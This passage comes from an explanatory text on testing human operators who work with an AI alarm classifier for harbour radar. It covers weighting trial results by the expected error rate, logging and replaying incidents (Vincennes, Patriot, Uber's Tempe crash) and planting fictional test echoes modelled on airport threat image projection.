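Display B scores higher in the trial, but display A would produce more correct decisions in service. Researchers can correct for this by measuring operators' performance separately for right and wrong AI answers, and weighting the two results by the AI error rate expected in service. If missed boats and needless calls differ in seriousness, researchers should weight those separately too.

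This weighting can't correct for people becoming more suspicious. To measure this effect, researchers can run a smaller group at the true error rate and compare its results with the main group's. They can also separately analyze how each person responds to the system's first wrong answer, before the person has had much reason to doubt the system. Using one response per person also avoids the repeated-trials problem, but relying on those responses alone requires 170 people per group.

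### Logging and replay

Trials can't include every situation, so the system also has to keep records once it is in service. Earlier sections recommended storing the raw measurement, the model version and the picture on the screen. The log should also include every alarm level, sentence and highlight, with the time it appeared, and the operator's actions. If the harbour system saves one picture per antenna turn during an alert, 590 alarms a month will produce about 8,300 pictures. At a megabyte each, they take up about 8 gigabytes, which costs very little to store.

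The Vincennes case shows why investigators can't depend on memory. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that the first official account described the airliner as diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet outside its corridor, but investigators found that it was climbing inside the corridor. Several crew members remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. According to the tapes, the airliner passed through that altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

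The tapes recorded the data available at the consoles and the buttons the crew pressed, but not which numbers anyone read. The investigators therefore never established why the petty officer reported a descent. They suggested that he might have confused the falling range figures with the altitude. For the Patriot cases, the Defense Science Board reports that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes.

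In Tempe, Uber gave investigators a playback of the sensor data, and a camera inside the car had recorded where the driver was looking. Uber had rarely used such recordings to monitor its drivers before the crash. A log prevents accidents only if someone looks at it, so a supervisor should review a random sample every month. The sample should include periods without alarms, because boats that the classifier missed won't appear in a log of alarms.

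Engineers can also run stored data through new software. Uber told the NTSB that its revised system would have recognised the pedestrian and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). That is Uber's own claim, and engineers can easily make software handle one known accident without preventing the next. A better replay test would include many ordinary recordings, to check that the change doesn't create new false alarms.

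Operators who take part in a replay shouldn't know how the incident ended. People who know that an aircraft was an airliner will immediately notice that it was climbing.

### Planting test cases in daily work

Airports also test baggage screeners while they work, using a method called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, which the screener has to report. The screener is then told that the threat was fictional, or that they missed it. The airport can use the results to calculate each screener's detection rate, which it couldn't do with real bombs because they are too rare.

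However, the detection rate covers only fictional threats. Laboratory experiments on visual search have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so regular fictional threats might help screeners stay alert. That is indirect evidence that the method works. A direct test would compare how many real bombs screeners miss with and without the method, but no airport sees enough bombs for that. Covert testers who carry dummy weapons through checkpoints could provide a better comparison, particularly if some checkpoints switched off the fictional images for a while.

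A similar method could measure how often controllers using the harbour display notice a boat that the system has not reported. The classifier produces 495 false alarms a month but misses only five boats, so collecting 170 missed boats would take almost three years. If software instead planted one realistic boat echo a day and suppressed its alarm, the harbour would have 170 cases in under six months.

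Planting one unreported boat a day would also raise the total from about five a month to 35. Controllers would then probably check the radar picture more often, as people in the simulated chemical plant did when more of the green lights hid faults. The extra checking may be useful, but it would probably fade if the tests stopped, so the measured detection rate would apply only while the tests continued.

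The planted echoes must look real. If controllers learn to recognise them by a slightly sharp edge, the test will measure how well they spot planted echoes instead. Engineers can check for this by asking controllers to sort a mixture of real and planted echoes. Controllers should do no better than chance if the planted echoes are realistic enough.

A planted boat must also never cause a real ferry to slow down. The software should reveal the test as soon as the controller tries to make the call, and should plant nothing while a real alarm is active. The log needs to mark every planted echo, or engineers may later train a new classifier on these echoes as if they came from real boats.

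A patrol boat could occasionally anchor in the harbour without telling the controller. Its echo would be real, so this would test the radar, the classifier and the display together. The boat could not safely anchor in front of a ferry, so testing that case, the most urgent one, would still need a planted echo or a simulator.
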